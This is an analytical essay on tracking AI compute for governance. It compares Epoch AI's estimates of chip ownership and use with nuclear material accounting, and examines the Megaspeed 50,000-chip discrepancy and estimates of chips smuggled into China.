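Most of the 15.7 million chips described as "traced to a named company" were not physically tracked. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. According to its *Methodology* for the ownership data, Epoch AI divides this half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each company's spending on equipment and buildings.

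Analysts attributed about 11% of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Meta. Keeping that share for 2025 would have implied that chips were a falling part of Meta's capital spending, even though Meta was putting more into AI. Epoch therefore raised the share to about 13%. This is sensible, but it is an inference about Meta's purchases, and an inspector could not use it to check whether Meta owns a particular chip.

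The evidence is better for a few companies. CoreWeave, which does little besides rent out AI chips, reported having 250,000 of them at the end of 2024 and has since published its power capacity every quarter. Epoch estimates that it had about 520,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 507,000 to 534,000. These few disclosures were enough to narrow the uncertainty to about 3% either way. If the largest owners all published their chip counts and power capacity, Epoch could probably estimate their holdings about as closely without a registry.

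The 3.36 million in the "other" row include the holdings of dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, national laboratories, and firms such as Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the 4.5 million outside the named companies could be traced with more work, leaving on the order of a million untraced. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

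I would put less weight on this limit than they do, because the "other" row is a remainder, what is left after subtracting one large estimate from another. An error of 5% in the total, or 1 million H100-equivalents, changes the remainder by 30%. Such an error has already occurred. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data explains that until 15 April 2026 the researchers had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from "other", which inflated both that category and the total by about 1 million. (Koopmanschap and Barten visited another Epoch page on 20 May, so their figures probably include the correction.)

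The limit also depends on Epoch's assumption that none of the chips it credits to CoreWeave, xAI or the five largest buyers went elsewhere. Epoch estimates smuggling to China separately.

### From owned to located

Epoch's dataset of large data centres covers sites with about 15% of the total, or 3 million H100-equivalents. The researchers find candidates in public sources and confirm them with permits, company documents and satellite images.

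The 15% of the world's compute that Epoch found is closer to a minimum for how much can be traced. Its small group of researchers looked only for large sites that they could verify publicly, without anybody's cooperation. A government could ask Microsoft for the addresses of its sites, so the other 85% isn't necessarily hidden.

Chips are easier to trace to a country than to an address. In October 2026, Epoch used customs records and domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share is nearly double the one in the ownership data. The two figures measure different things, since a company from one country can run data centres in another, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. They may also cover different periods.

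### From located to used

Knowing who owns AI chips and where they are does not identify who uses them, as a data centre in Abilene, Texas, shows. Epoch estimates that it held about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, the companies Crusoe and Blue Owl own or part-own the site, and OpenAI uses the computing power. A chip registry would list Oracle, a site registry would probably list Crusoe, and a run registry would list OpenAI. All three entries would be correct, but an official would need a common identifier to see that they concern the same machines.

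Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and serving their models in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
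| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 30% of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic, first and third in the table, own almost none of the hardware they use.

The Google estimate shows how much drops out between owning chips and using them for frontier models. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the researchers start with 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned. They assume that only 69% were running, because new chips take between half a quarter and two quarters to install. That leaves 3.42 million. Google said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business, which includes outside customers. Epoch then guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

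3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

The published figure of 1.58 million differs slightly because it comes from a simulation over ranges rather than a single multiplication. The two DeepMind shares are the weakest inputs. Epoch says they required significant guesswork, and they are the main reason the upper end of DeepMind's interval is two and a half times the lower end.

The estimate for OpenAI is better supported. OpenAI disclosed that it used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converts this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A second method, which starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million, close to the first result. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. The figure for Anthropic starts from a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, which OpenAI estimated in a memo to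 investors. Epoch widens the interval because this estimate comes from a competitor.

Training is only part of this use. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and R&D, which includes training. Epoch found earlier that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A run registry that recorded every final run would therefore cover well under half of OpenAI's compute, and a much smaller share of the world's.

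### China's official total

China's reported national total is 1,882 exaflops, where one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second. Converting that figure into H100-equivalents requires knowing the bit length of the operations, even though it looks more precise than Epoch's estimate.

| If the total counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 0.95 million |
| 16-bit operations | 1.9 million |
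| 32-bit operations, at half the 16-bit speed | 3.8 million |

Epoch's figure of 1.12 million for China lies between the first two rows. The official total is 15% below it on the 8-bit reading and 70% above it on the 16-bit reading.

The two counts may also differ in what they include. A national total could include machines that foreign companies operate in China and ordinary processors, which are not AI chips. Epoch counts chips that Chinese companies bought openly, wherever those chips are. Without the official definition and date, it is hard to tell whether the national total supports or contradicts Epoch's estimate. A worldwide registry would have the same problem with every member state's declaration unless it set one unit in advance or, better, asked for the number of chips of each model.

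### Using the estimates as a denominator

A registry's operators can use Epoch's figures to estimate how complete the registry is. If owners had declared 8 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, coverage would have been around 40%, and no plausible error in Epoch's total would raise that to 90%. Operators can also use the estimates to check individual owners' declarations. A declaration of 2 million from Google would be hard to believe, because Epoch's 90% interval for Google's holdings runs from 4.25 million to 5.85 million.

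For Nvidia's chips, the comparison is reasonably independent of what owners declare, because Nvidia reports its revenue to investors and a chip that its buyer hides still appears in the sales figures. Huawei's chips lack this check because Epoch has only analysts' estimates for them.

The estimates are little use for finding one missing cluster. A 1% error in a total of 20 million is 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for six of the 32,000-chip clusters that could each complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The Oracle mistake alone was the size of about 30 such clusters. Google could leave 100,000 chips out of its declaration and still be well inside Epoch's interval. To notice a gap of that size, a regulator would need records of individual chips from the factory onwards.

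## How would material accounting for AI chips work?

Nuclear inspectors have kept comparable records for uranium and plutonium for more than fifty years. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that countries which have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons must declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check these declarations. Their main tool is the material balance, which compares the stock the records imply with the stock the inspectors find.

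### The nuclear balance

The account covers a fixed period, often a year, between two physical counts:

opening stock + receipts − removals − counted closing stock = unaccounted-for quantity

Suppose a plant's records show that it started the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped out 35 kg. It should end the year with 105 kg. If inspectors measure 104.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for.

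Even when no plutonium has been diverted, a plant's accounts rarely balance to exactly zero. Much of the plutonium is in liquids and powders, and some sticks to the inside of pipes, so staff can only weigh, sample and estimate it. For plants that extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1%. A large one can process 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, which makes the uncertainty about 80 kg.

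Inspectors judge whether 80 kg is a lot by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The measurement uncertainty at the large plant is therefore ten significant quantities, so inspectors there cannot rely on the balance alone and also seal containers and install cameras.

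Operators divide their sites into balance areas and measure the material that crosses between them, so a discrepancy points to a particular building or process. When material moves between sites, the sender and the receiver both report it, and inspectors compare the two figures.

Measurement is much simpler at an ordinary power reactor. The fuel arrives in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors count them, and none should be missing. AI chips are more like these assemblies than like plutonium in a pipe.

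### Two first declarations

A material balance starts from an opening stock, which the country itself reports in the first year. If the country hides some of its stock before the first count, every later balance can still show nothing missing. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem twice in the early 1990s, with different results.

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea reported about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste. Plutonium slowly produces americium as it ages, so a laboratory can estimate when somebody last purified it. The samples pointed to at least three rounds of extraction between 1989 and 1991, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium. The declaration was probably incomplete, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing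 amount was grams or kilograms.

The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

South Africa submitted its first declaration in October 1991. It had run an enrichment plant for more than a decade, so the inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. They used years of operating records to compare the uranium that went in with the product and waste that came out. The first calculations left some uranium-235 unexplained. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. Inspectors then gained access to the weapons programme's sites, staff and surviving records,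 and the IAEA concluded that year that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

In both countries, the inspectors reconstructed past production because a count of the declared stock could not have settled the question. Part of this would be easier for chips, because the company that owns an AI chip has usually bought it from a seller that has its own records. North Korea ran its own reactor and extraction plant, so the government being checked held all the production records. But a chip has no equivalent of americium, so if the sales records are false or missing, a laboratory cannot recover them from the silicon.

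Baker reviewed the nuclear record and found no case in which a country tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full IAEA safeguards, though a few countries, such as Yugoslavia and South Korea, reportedly diverted tiny amounts. However, the older safeguards repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Good accounting at declared sites may have led countries that wanted to cheat to build secret facilities instead.

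### From wafer to scrap

A chip starts as one of many identical rectangles, called dies, that a factory prints on a silicon wafer. About 60 dies of the H100's size fit on a wafer, and some don't work. A packaging plant then mounts each working die next to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the world's HBM. The packaged chip is the first object a registry could sensibly list.

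Server makers mount the chips on boards, often eight to a board, and build the boards into servers. After that, invoices and customs papers may count boards, servers or whole cabinets instead of chips, so the registry would need the serial number of each chip in each server. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, so the buyer named on its invoices can be one or two steps removed from the final owner.

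| Stage | Who could report | What they know | How chips could drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Manufacturer | Wafers started, dies that work | Under-reported output |
| Packaging | Packaging plant, memory makers | Dies and memory received, chips finished | Good chips written off as failures |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Serial numbers in each server | Unreported spares |
| Sale and transport | Distributors, resellers, shippers | Buyer, delivery address | Diversion on the way, unreported resale |
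| Use | Owner | Location of each chip | Unreported moves |
| Repair | Chipmaker or service company | Serial numbers of old and new chips | Repaired chips that re-enter use unlisted |
| Disposal | Recycler | Serial numbers of destroyed chips | False reports of destruction |

Each stage can be a balance area. If a server maker reports sending 500 chips and the buyer reports receiving 480, the regulator knows which shipment to investigate.

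Baker suggests a check for most of these stages, mainly adapted from nuclear practice. He does this to show that the checks are possible, not to recommend them. Inspectors could check for under-reported production by putting instruments on the chip-making machines, tracking the factory's purchases of materials and monitoring what leaves the site. They could look for secret factories by watching for construction and tracking the sales of companies that supply chip factories. Cameras could monitor chips in transit. His imagined treaty would also allow powerful chips only in factories, data centres, storage, disposal sites or transit between them, so a chip found anywhere else would itself be a violation.

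Repairs are likely to cause many honest errors. Suppose a data centre returns a faulty chip under warranty and receives a replacement, but nobody updates the registry. The total is still correct, but the registry lists a chip that has gone and omits one that has arrived. A regulator who compares only totals will notice neither mistake. The returned chip may then be repaired and sold to someone else.

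An easy way for an owner to hide a working chip is to report it as scrap. If owners scrapped 5% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents in a year, and 1% of those reports were false, about 10,000 H100-equivalents would leave the registry while still working. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction, or that owners store old chips until they are obsolete. Storage is fairly promising for chips, though it would be useless for plutonium, which stays dangerous for thousands of years. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, likewise propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility that destroys them.

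### Checking production against memory and packaging

Inspectors in South Africa compared what a plant consumed with what it produced. The same method works for AI chips, because most of them need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and few companies supply either. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes monitoring key materials among its tracing tools.

The following example uses invented round numbers. A chipmaker declares that it made 1 million chips in a year, each with eight stacks of HBM, as in Nvidia's B200. The memory makers report that they delivered 9 million stacks to it. It had 400,000 stacks in its stockpile at the start of the year, and inspectors count 700,000 at the end. It therefore used 8.7 million. If 95% of the packages worked, it could have made:

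8.7 million ÷ 8 × 0.95 ≈ 1,033,000 chips

This is 33,000 more than it declared. The packaging plant's records give a second upper limit. If the plant processed 70,000 packaging wafers with room for 16 chips each, again with 95% working, it could have made about 1,064,000 chips. The lower of the two limits applies, so the 33,000 chips still need explaining.

Low yield may explain almost all of the gap. If only 92% of the packages worked, the memory would have been enough for about 1,000,500 chips. Each percentage point of yield changes the estimate by about 11,000 chips, as does an error of roughly 90,000 stacks in the stockpile. If a plant kept its rejected packages, inspectors could count them to check the yield.

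Stockpiles from before the first count are harder to check. Chinese companies bought large amounts of foreign HBM in 2024, ahead of the American restrictions that December. If a registry started later, its staff would find chips coming out of a factory with no matching deliveries of memory, and would have to rely on the maker's own figure for its stockpile. The method also misses AI chips that use other kinds of memory. It is better at exposing a large hidden production line than at proving that nobody kept back a few thousand chips.

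### How many missing chips matter?

A chip registry also needs a significant quantity, and it can take one from the rules on training runs. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. On the working assumptions, such a run takes:

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 3,200 H100s

Such a run would use about 3,200 H100-equivalents, or 0.016% of the estimated stock of 20.2 million at the end of 2025. The same run would need only about 1,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which fit into 18 of its 72-chip cabinets. A registry with 99.9% coverage would miss about 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough for six such runs at once.

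Higher thresholds are more forgiving:

| Size of run | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of the stock | Coverage needed to rule out one hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 0.016% | 99.984% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 0.16% | 99.84% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The last column assumes the worst case, that one organisation holds all the missing chips. If the 20,000 chips belong to thousands of small owners who forgot to register, they are no use for a large training run unless somebody collects them. The regulator can't tell from the total which is true.

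The main difference from nuclear material accounting is time. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb however long the owner waits, but a smaller group of chips can complete the same training run if it has longer. About 790 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A regulator that counts chips once a year therefore has to detect a much smaller number of missing chips than one that counts every quarter. The IAEA also has a goal for speed, which is to detect missing separated plutonium within about a month. The number of chips needed also depends on utilisation. On Shavit's cautious assumption that chips run at full speed, the 90-day figure falls from 3,200 to about 1,300.

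Baker points out that inspectors must also tolerate less error in each part of a system than in the whole, because the errors add up. If 40 national registries each omitted 400 H100s, no single registry would be missing a significant quantity, but together they would be missing 16,000 chips, or five significant quantities.

### The opening census

Aarne and Petrie propose a census to establish the opening stock. They write mainly about a future type of AI chip with a built-in security processor, which could prove to outsiders how the owner uses the chip. Millions of older chips without that processor would still exist, and an international body would have to find and register them, starting from chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. After that, the registry would cover both types of chip, as well as data centres, chip factories and chipmaking machines.

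They expect the census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most AI chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls already require some record-keeping. This is plausible for the five cloud companies to which Epoch AI attributes about half of Nvidia's sales, but less plausible for smaller cloud companies, resellers and second-hand buyers.

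A census would compare two lists of serial numbers, the chips that makers say they shipped and the chips that owners say they have. Suppose the makers list 20.2 million, the owners list 19.5 million, and recyclers can document 400,000 destroyed. That leaves a large number unaccounted for, 300,000 chips. Unlike a missing kilogram of plutonium, each of these chips has a serial number and a last recorded holder, whom the regulator can ask where it went. Some serial numbers will probably appear only on the owners' list, which means a maker's records are incomplete or somebody has invented or copied a number. All owners would have to report for the same date, or a chip sold during the census might appear twice or not at all.

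Material accounting would miss a chip that both its maker and its owner left off their lists. A maker such as Nvidia, which reports its revenue to investors, is unlikely to do this, but it is easier to imagine where a government has influence over both companies. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments may get companies to falsify records, and that nobody could conclusively prove that secret government data centres do not exist. They would be content to reduce the missing compute to a level comparable to other marginal sources, such as gaming chips. That may be a reasonable aim for governing only the most powerful models, but it would not meet the 99.984% in the table.

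Delaying the census makes it harder because companies may discard old records, but easier because the oldest chips wear out and become a smaller part of the stock. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years, so the paperwork for the first H100s, which Nvidia shipped in late 2022, may start to disappear in late 2027. Aarne and Petrie suggest a low size threshold for registering data-centre chips from the beginning. They think a registry would cost little to run, and regulators could later extend supervision to chips already on the list.

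### Megaspeed: 50,000 chips to explain

The closest thing to a public test of chip accounting is the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips in Southeast Asia to customers including the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg found from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were from the Blackwell generation.

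US officials suspected that some of the chips sold to Megaspeed had gone to China. Nvidia visited 12 data centres belonging to eight companies in three countries and sent its inventory checks to BIS. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg then compared Nvidia's figures with trade records and found that Nvidia had reported 50,000 fewer chips to the government than its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed (*Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, reprinted in Hindustan Times).

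Subtracting 50,000 from 136,000 implies that Nvidia had accounted for about 86,000, although this is an inference and not a published count. The balance is then:

0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 ≈ 50,000 chips

The opening stock of zero is probably close. The company was a Chinese gaming business called 7Road International until 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*. The zero for removals means only that no sales, exports or scrapping are publicly documented.

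The closing figure is the least certain. The reported shortfall is in Nvidia's count of sales, which is different from a shortfall in the chips physically present in data centres. If Nvidia's list left out chips that its partners had sold, its staff could have found every chip on the list and still missed 50,000, so the inventory would have been correct but incomplete.

#### Innocent and suspicious explanations

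The missing chips may have been in storage. In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked additional warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It would not say how many chips it had found, so outsiders cannot update the balance.

Timing could explain part of the gap. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, the month Nvidia declared the inventory in order. If Bloomberg's total includes these chips and they arrived after the visits, they would account for about a third of the 50,000. Customs data can also contain errors. A server that moved from Indonesia to Malaysia might appear in both countries' import figures, and a clerk might confuse boards with chips. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* mentions a record of a chip baseboard shipment for Speedmatrix,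 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, on 18 November 2025. Bloomberg may well have corrected for such problems, but its published figures are not enough to determine how much of the gap is real.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia also says the Commerce Department has since let it send parts and replacement components. But the November imports included 17,544 of the newest chips, which seem unlikely to be spare parts. They may have come from a partner's existing stock. Wherever they came from, Nvidia's ban did not stop deliveries, which is a good reason for a registry to collect reports from server makers and distributors too.

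Other evidence gives more reason for suspicion. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they did not have Megaspeed's hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, cites the company as an example of opaque ownership. Such opacity would make even the "owner" column of a registry difficult to fill in.

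Megaspeed categorically denies diverting chips. In a December 2025 statement, which it reposted in November 2026, it said inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*.

#### Three inquiries and an inventory

Malaysia's trade ministry rejects part of that account. It said on 13 November 2026 that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that its visits to their data centres were routine monitoring, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. The ministry is now working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix sent any of its chips abroad. For exports before the permit rule of July 2025, it has to rely on customs declarations, so the removals figure in the material balance is least reliable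 for the company's first two years.

Singapore's police are investigating companies that exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia. They are examining whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. Megaspeed told Bloomberg that the Singapore inquiry had ended earlier in 2026 with no action against the company. The Ministry of Home Affairs said on 31 October, and again on 12 November, that the investigation was still open.

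The American inquiry is the oldest. Unusually, the Commerce and Justice departments published an account of it, the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the timeline. Commerce opened the case in 2024, asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales, and made an on-site check with Singaporean officials in June. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announces no charges. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work in late 2025, and that BIS had made no progress since.

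So far, the Malaysian and Singaporean inquiries have not found that Megaspeed's hardware reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left Malaysia. The authorities are still checking the export records, so the lack of findings is weak evidence that all the chips are in Malaysia.

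On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The company did not say how many it owns or which models, and it does not appear to have published a result yet. The 50,000 chips could complete about 15 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days if they were all H100s, and nearly 40 if they were all Blackwells.

The law firm works for the company it is checking, so outsiders will want more than a total. A convincing report would match the serial number of each chip to a sales record, include the warehouses, and document every chip that Megaspeed has sold, returned or scrapped. The firm would also need invoices from the server makers, because Nvidia's list of partner sales fell 50,000 short.

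## Which compute falls outside the records?

Orphaned compute consists of working chips for which no current, identifiable owner is accountable to any registry. The equivalent for radioactive material is what regulators call an orphan source. A source is a sealed capsule of radioactive material, of the kind that hospitals use to treat tumours and engineers use to inspect metal. The IAEA's *Revision of the Code of Conduct* (2003) defines a source as an orphan if it has never been under regulatory control, or if it has been abandoned, lost, misplaced, stolen or transferred without authorisation.

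The IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* recommends that every country keep a national register of at least its most dangerous sources and have a strategy for regaining control of orphan sources. The IAEA's board approved the Code in September 2003, but it is not legally binding.

### A working registry and its losses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs a register of this kind for radioactive sources, the National Source Tracking System. An NRC rule (2006) requires manufacturers to give each source a unique serial number. It also requires licence holders to declare an opening inventory, report transfers and disposals, and check the system's records against their actual stock once a year. The proposed chip registries would work in much the same way, on a larger scale. The NRC says its system tracks more than 76,000 sources held by about 1,400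 licence holders, while CoreWeave alone had 250,000 AI chips at the end of 2024.

The National Source Tracking System records transactions and does not follow radioactive sources in real time, so a licence holder can move a source between its own approved sites without reporting it. If someone finds a source in a field, officials can look up who last had it. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System* also calls loss, theft and export "reversible endpoints". The entry stays in the database, and officials reactivate it if the source is found or returns to the country. A chip registry could easily do the same by keeping the entries of chips that their owners report as scrapped, lost or exported.

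The IAEA keeps a separate database of incidents such as theft, loss and smuggling, which lists 4,626 cases from 1993 to 2025. Of these, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. Nuclear Engineering International reports that almost 55% of the thefts, about 400, happened during authorised transport, and that the material is still missing in more than 59% of those cases. That is roughly 240 thefts. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, nearly 8% of all incidents were probably related to trafficking or malicious use, and 68% probably were not.

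Countries can report only the losses they notice. In March 2025, a routine audit in New Mexico found that a small nickel-63 source was missing from a laboratory instrument. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 19, 2025* (2025) dates the last confirmed physical check to 1995. The source was too weak to fall under the national tracking system, so the system's yearly reconciliation did not cover it.

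For bookkeeping, chips are a lot like radioactive sources. Both are durable objects with serial numbers, and owners can lose track of either through carelessness. Missing chips are harder to find, though. The Code recommends monitoring at scrapyards and customs posts because sources give off radiation, but a chip in a crate gives off nothing. People who find an abandoned source also usually want to get rid of it, and the US Department of Energy collects some unwanted ones, whereas whoever has a working H100 will want to keep it because it is valuable.

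Chips are easier to regulate than radioactive sources in one respect, because chips scattered among many small owners are of little use for a large training run, while even a single strong source can injure people.

The categories of missing compute described below overlap. An H100 sold in 2023 and smuggled in 2024, for example, counts both as a chip sold before any registry began and as a diverted chip, so adding up the sizes of these categories would count some chips twice.

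### Chips diverted to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI compute would have arrived illegally. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent.

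Every chip smuggled into China has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user there. Epoch's researchers estimated the total twice, once from evidence of chips leaving the supply chain and once from evidence of chips reaching users in China.

#### The estimate from alleged diversions

A database of allegations about exports in 2024 and 2025, compiled from indictments and investigative journalism, covers about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for 89% of that computing power.

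The larger case concerns the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors indicted several of its employees for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that was sending it on to China. Epoch converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. No court had ruled on the allegations when Epoch published. By Epoch's account, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. Epoch assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of hardware reached China.

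The other large case is the 50,000-chip gap in Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's hardware, which Epoch converts to 111,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and Epoch says anywhere from zero to 50,000 could have gone to China.

The calculation then has two steps. The researchers reduce the alleged total to allow for claims that are false or exaggerated, and divide the result by the share of all diversion that they think has come to light:

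alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share detected = total diverted

A rough version with the middle of each range shows how this works. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest come to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, which brings the figure down to 153,000. The total then depends on the detection rate:

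| Share of diversion detected | Total diverted (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch's own simulation varies all the inputs at once and gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that spread comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The accuracy of the reports matters much less, since raising it from 61% to 94%, Epoch's full range, increases the total by only about half.

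The detection rate is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch's median is 25%, and its interval is 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note. The researchers used tax evasion and corporate fraud as reference points, putting their detection rates at 25% and 33%. They argue that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but we still don't know how many offenders nobody has caught.

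A single case can also change the estimate substantially. Without the Supermicro indictment, the same method and 25% figure would have given less than half the total. Another case of that size could be under investigation now. Epoch notes that a long time passed between BIS's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the company in question and the indictment that made the allegations public.

#### The estimate from resale

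For the Chinese side, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. They took this approach from a 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The evidence comes mostly from newspapers. The Wall Street Journal, for example, reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them.

For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplied together, these ranges give a total between about 8,000 and 1.8 million chips, so the estimate is imprecise. For 2025, when journalists counted sellers less often, Epoch assumes a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers. It also allows for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China and, according to the Financial Times, smugglers moved more than $1 billion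 of AI chips.

Some buyers arrange their own imports and never deal with these sellers. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the market and scales the result up to include the rest. The resulting median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

#### Combining and comparing the estimates

Epoch averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on alleged diversions because indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging narrows the interval, which would be fully justified only if their errors were independent. But several cases appear in both estimates, and both rely heavily on journalism, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

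There are two main earlier estimates. CNAS put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 140,000, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, used that figure as a starting point for 2025. Epoch's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets, gives slightly different numbers for CNAS:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
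| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100-equivalents, cumulative | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch's chip counts are 24–30% higher than earlier counts, but its estimates of computing power are about 54% higher because it assumes the smuggled chips were newer. It assumes that 83% of those smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in CNAS's estimate, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

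The intervals overlap substantially, but the overlap is weaker confirmation than it seems because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's number and Epoch borrowed CNAS's method for the resale side. The estimate from alleged diversions is the most independent of the three approaches, and its median of 530,000 falls between ChinaTalk's total and Epoch's.

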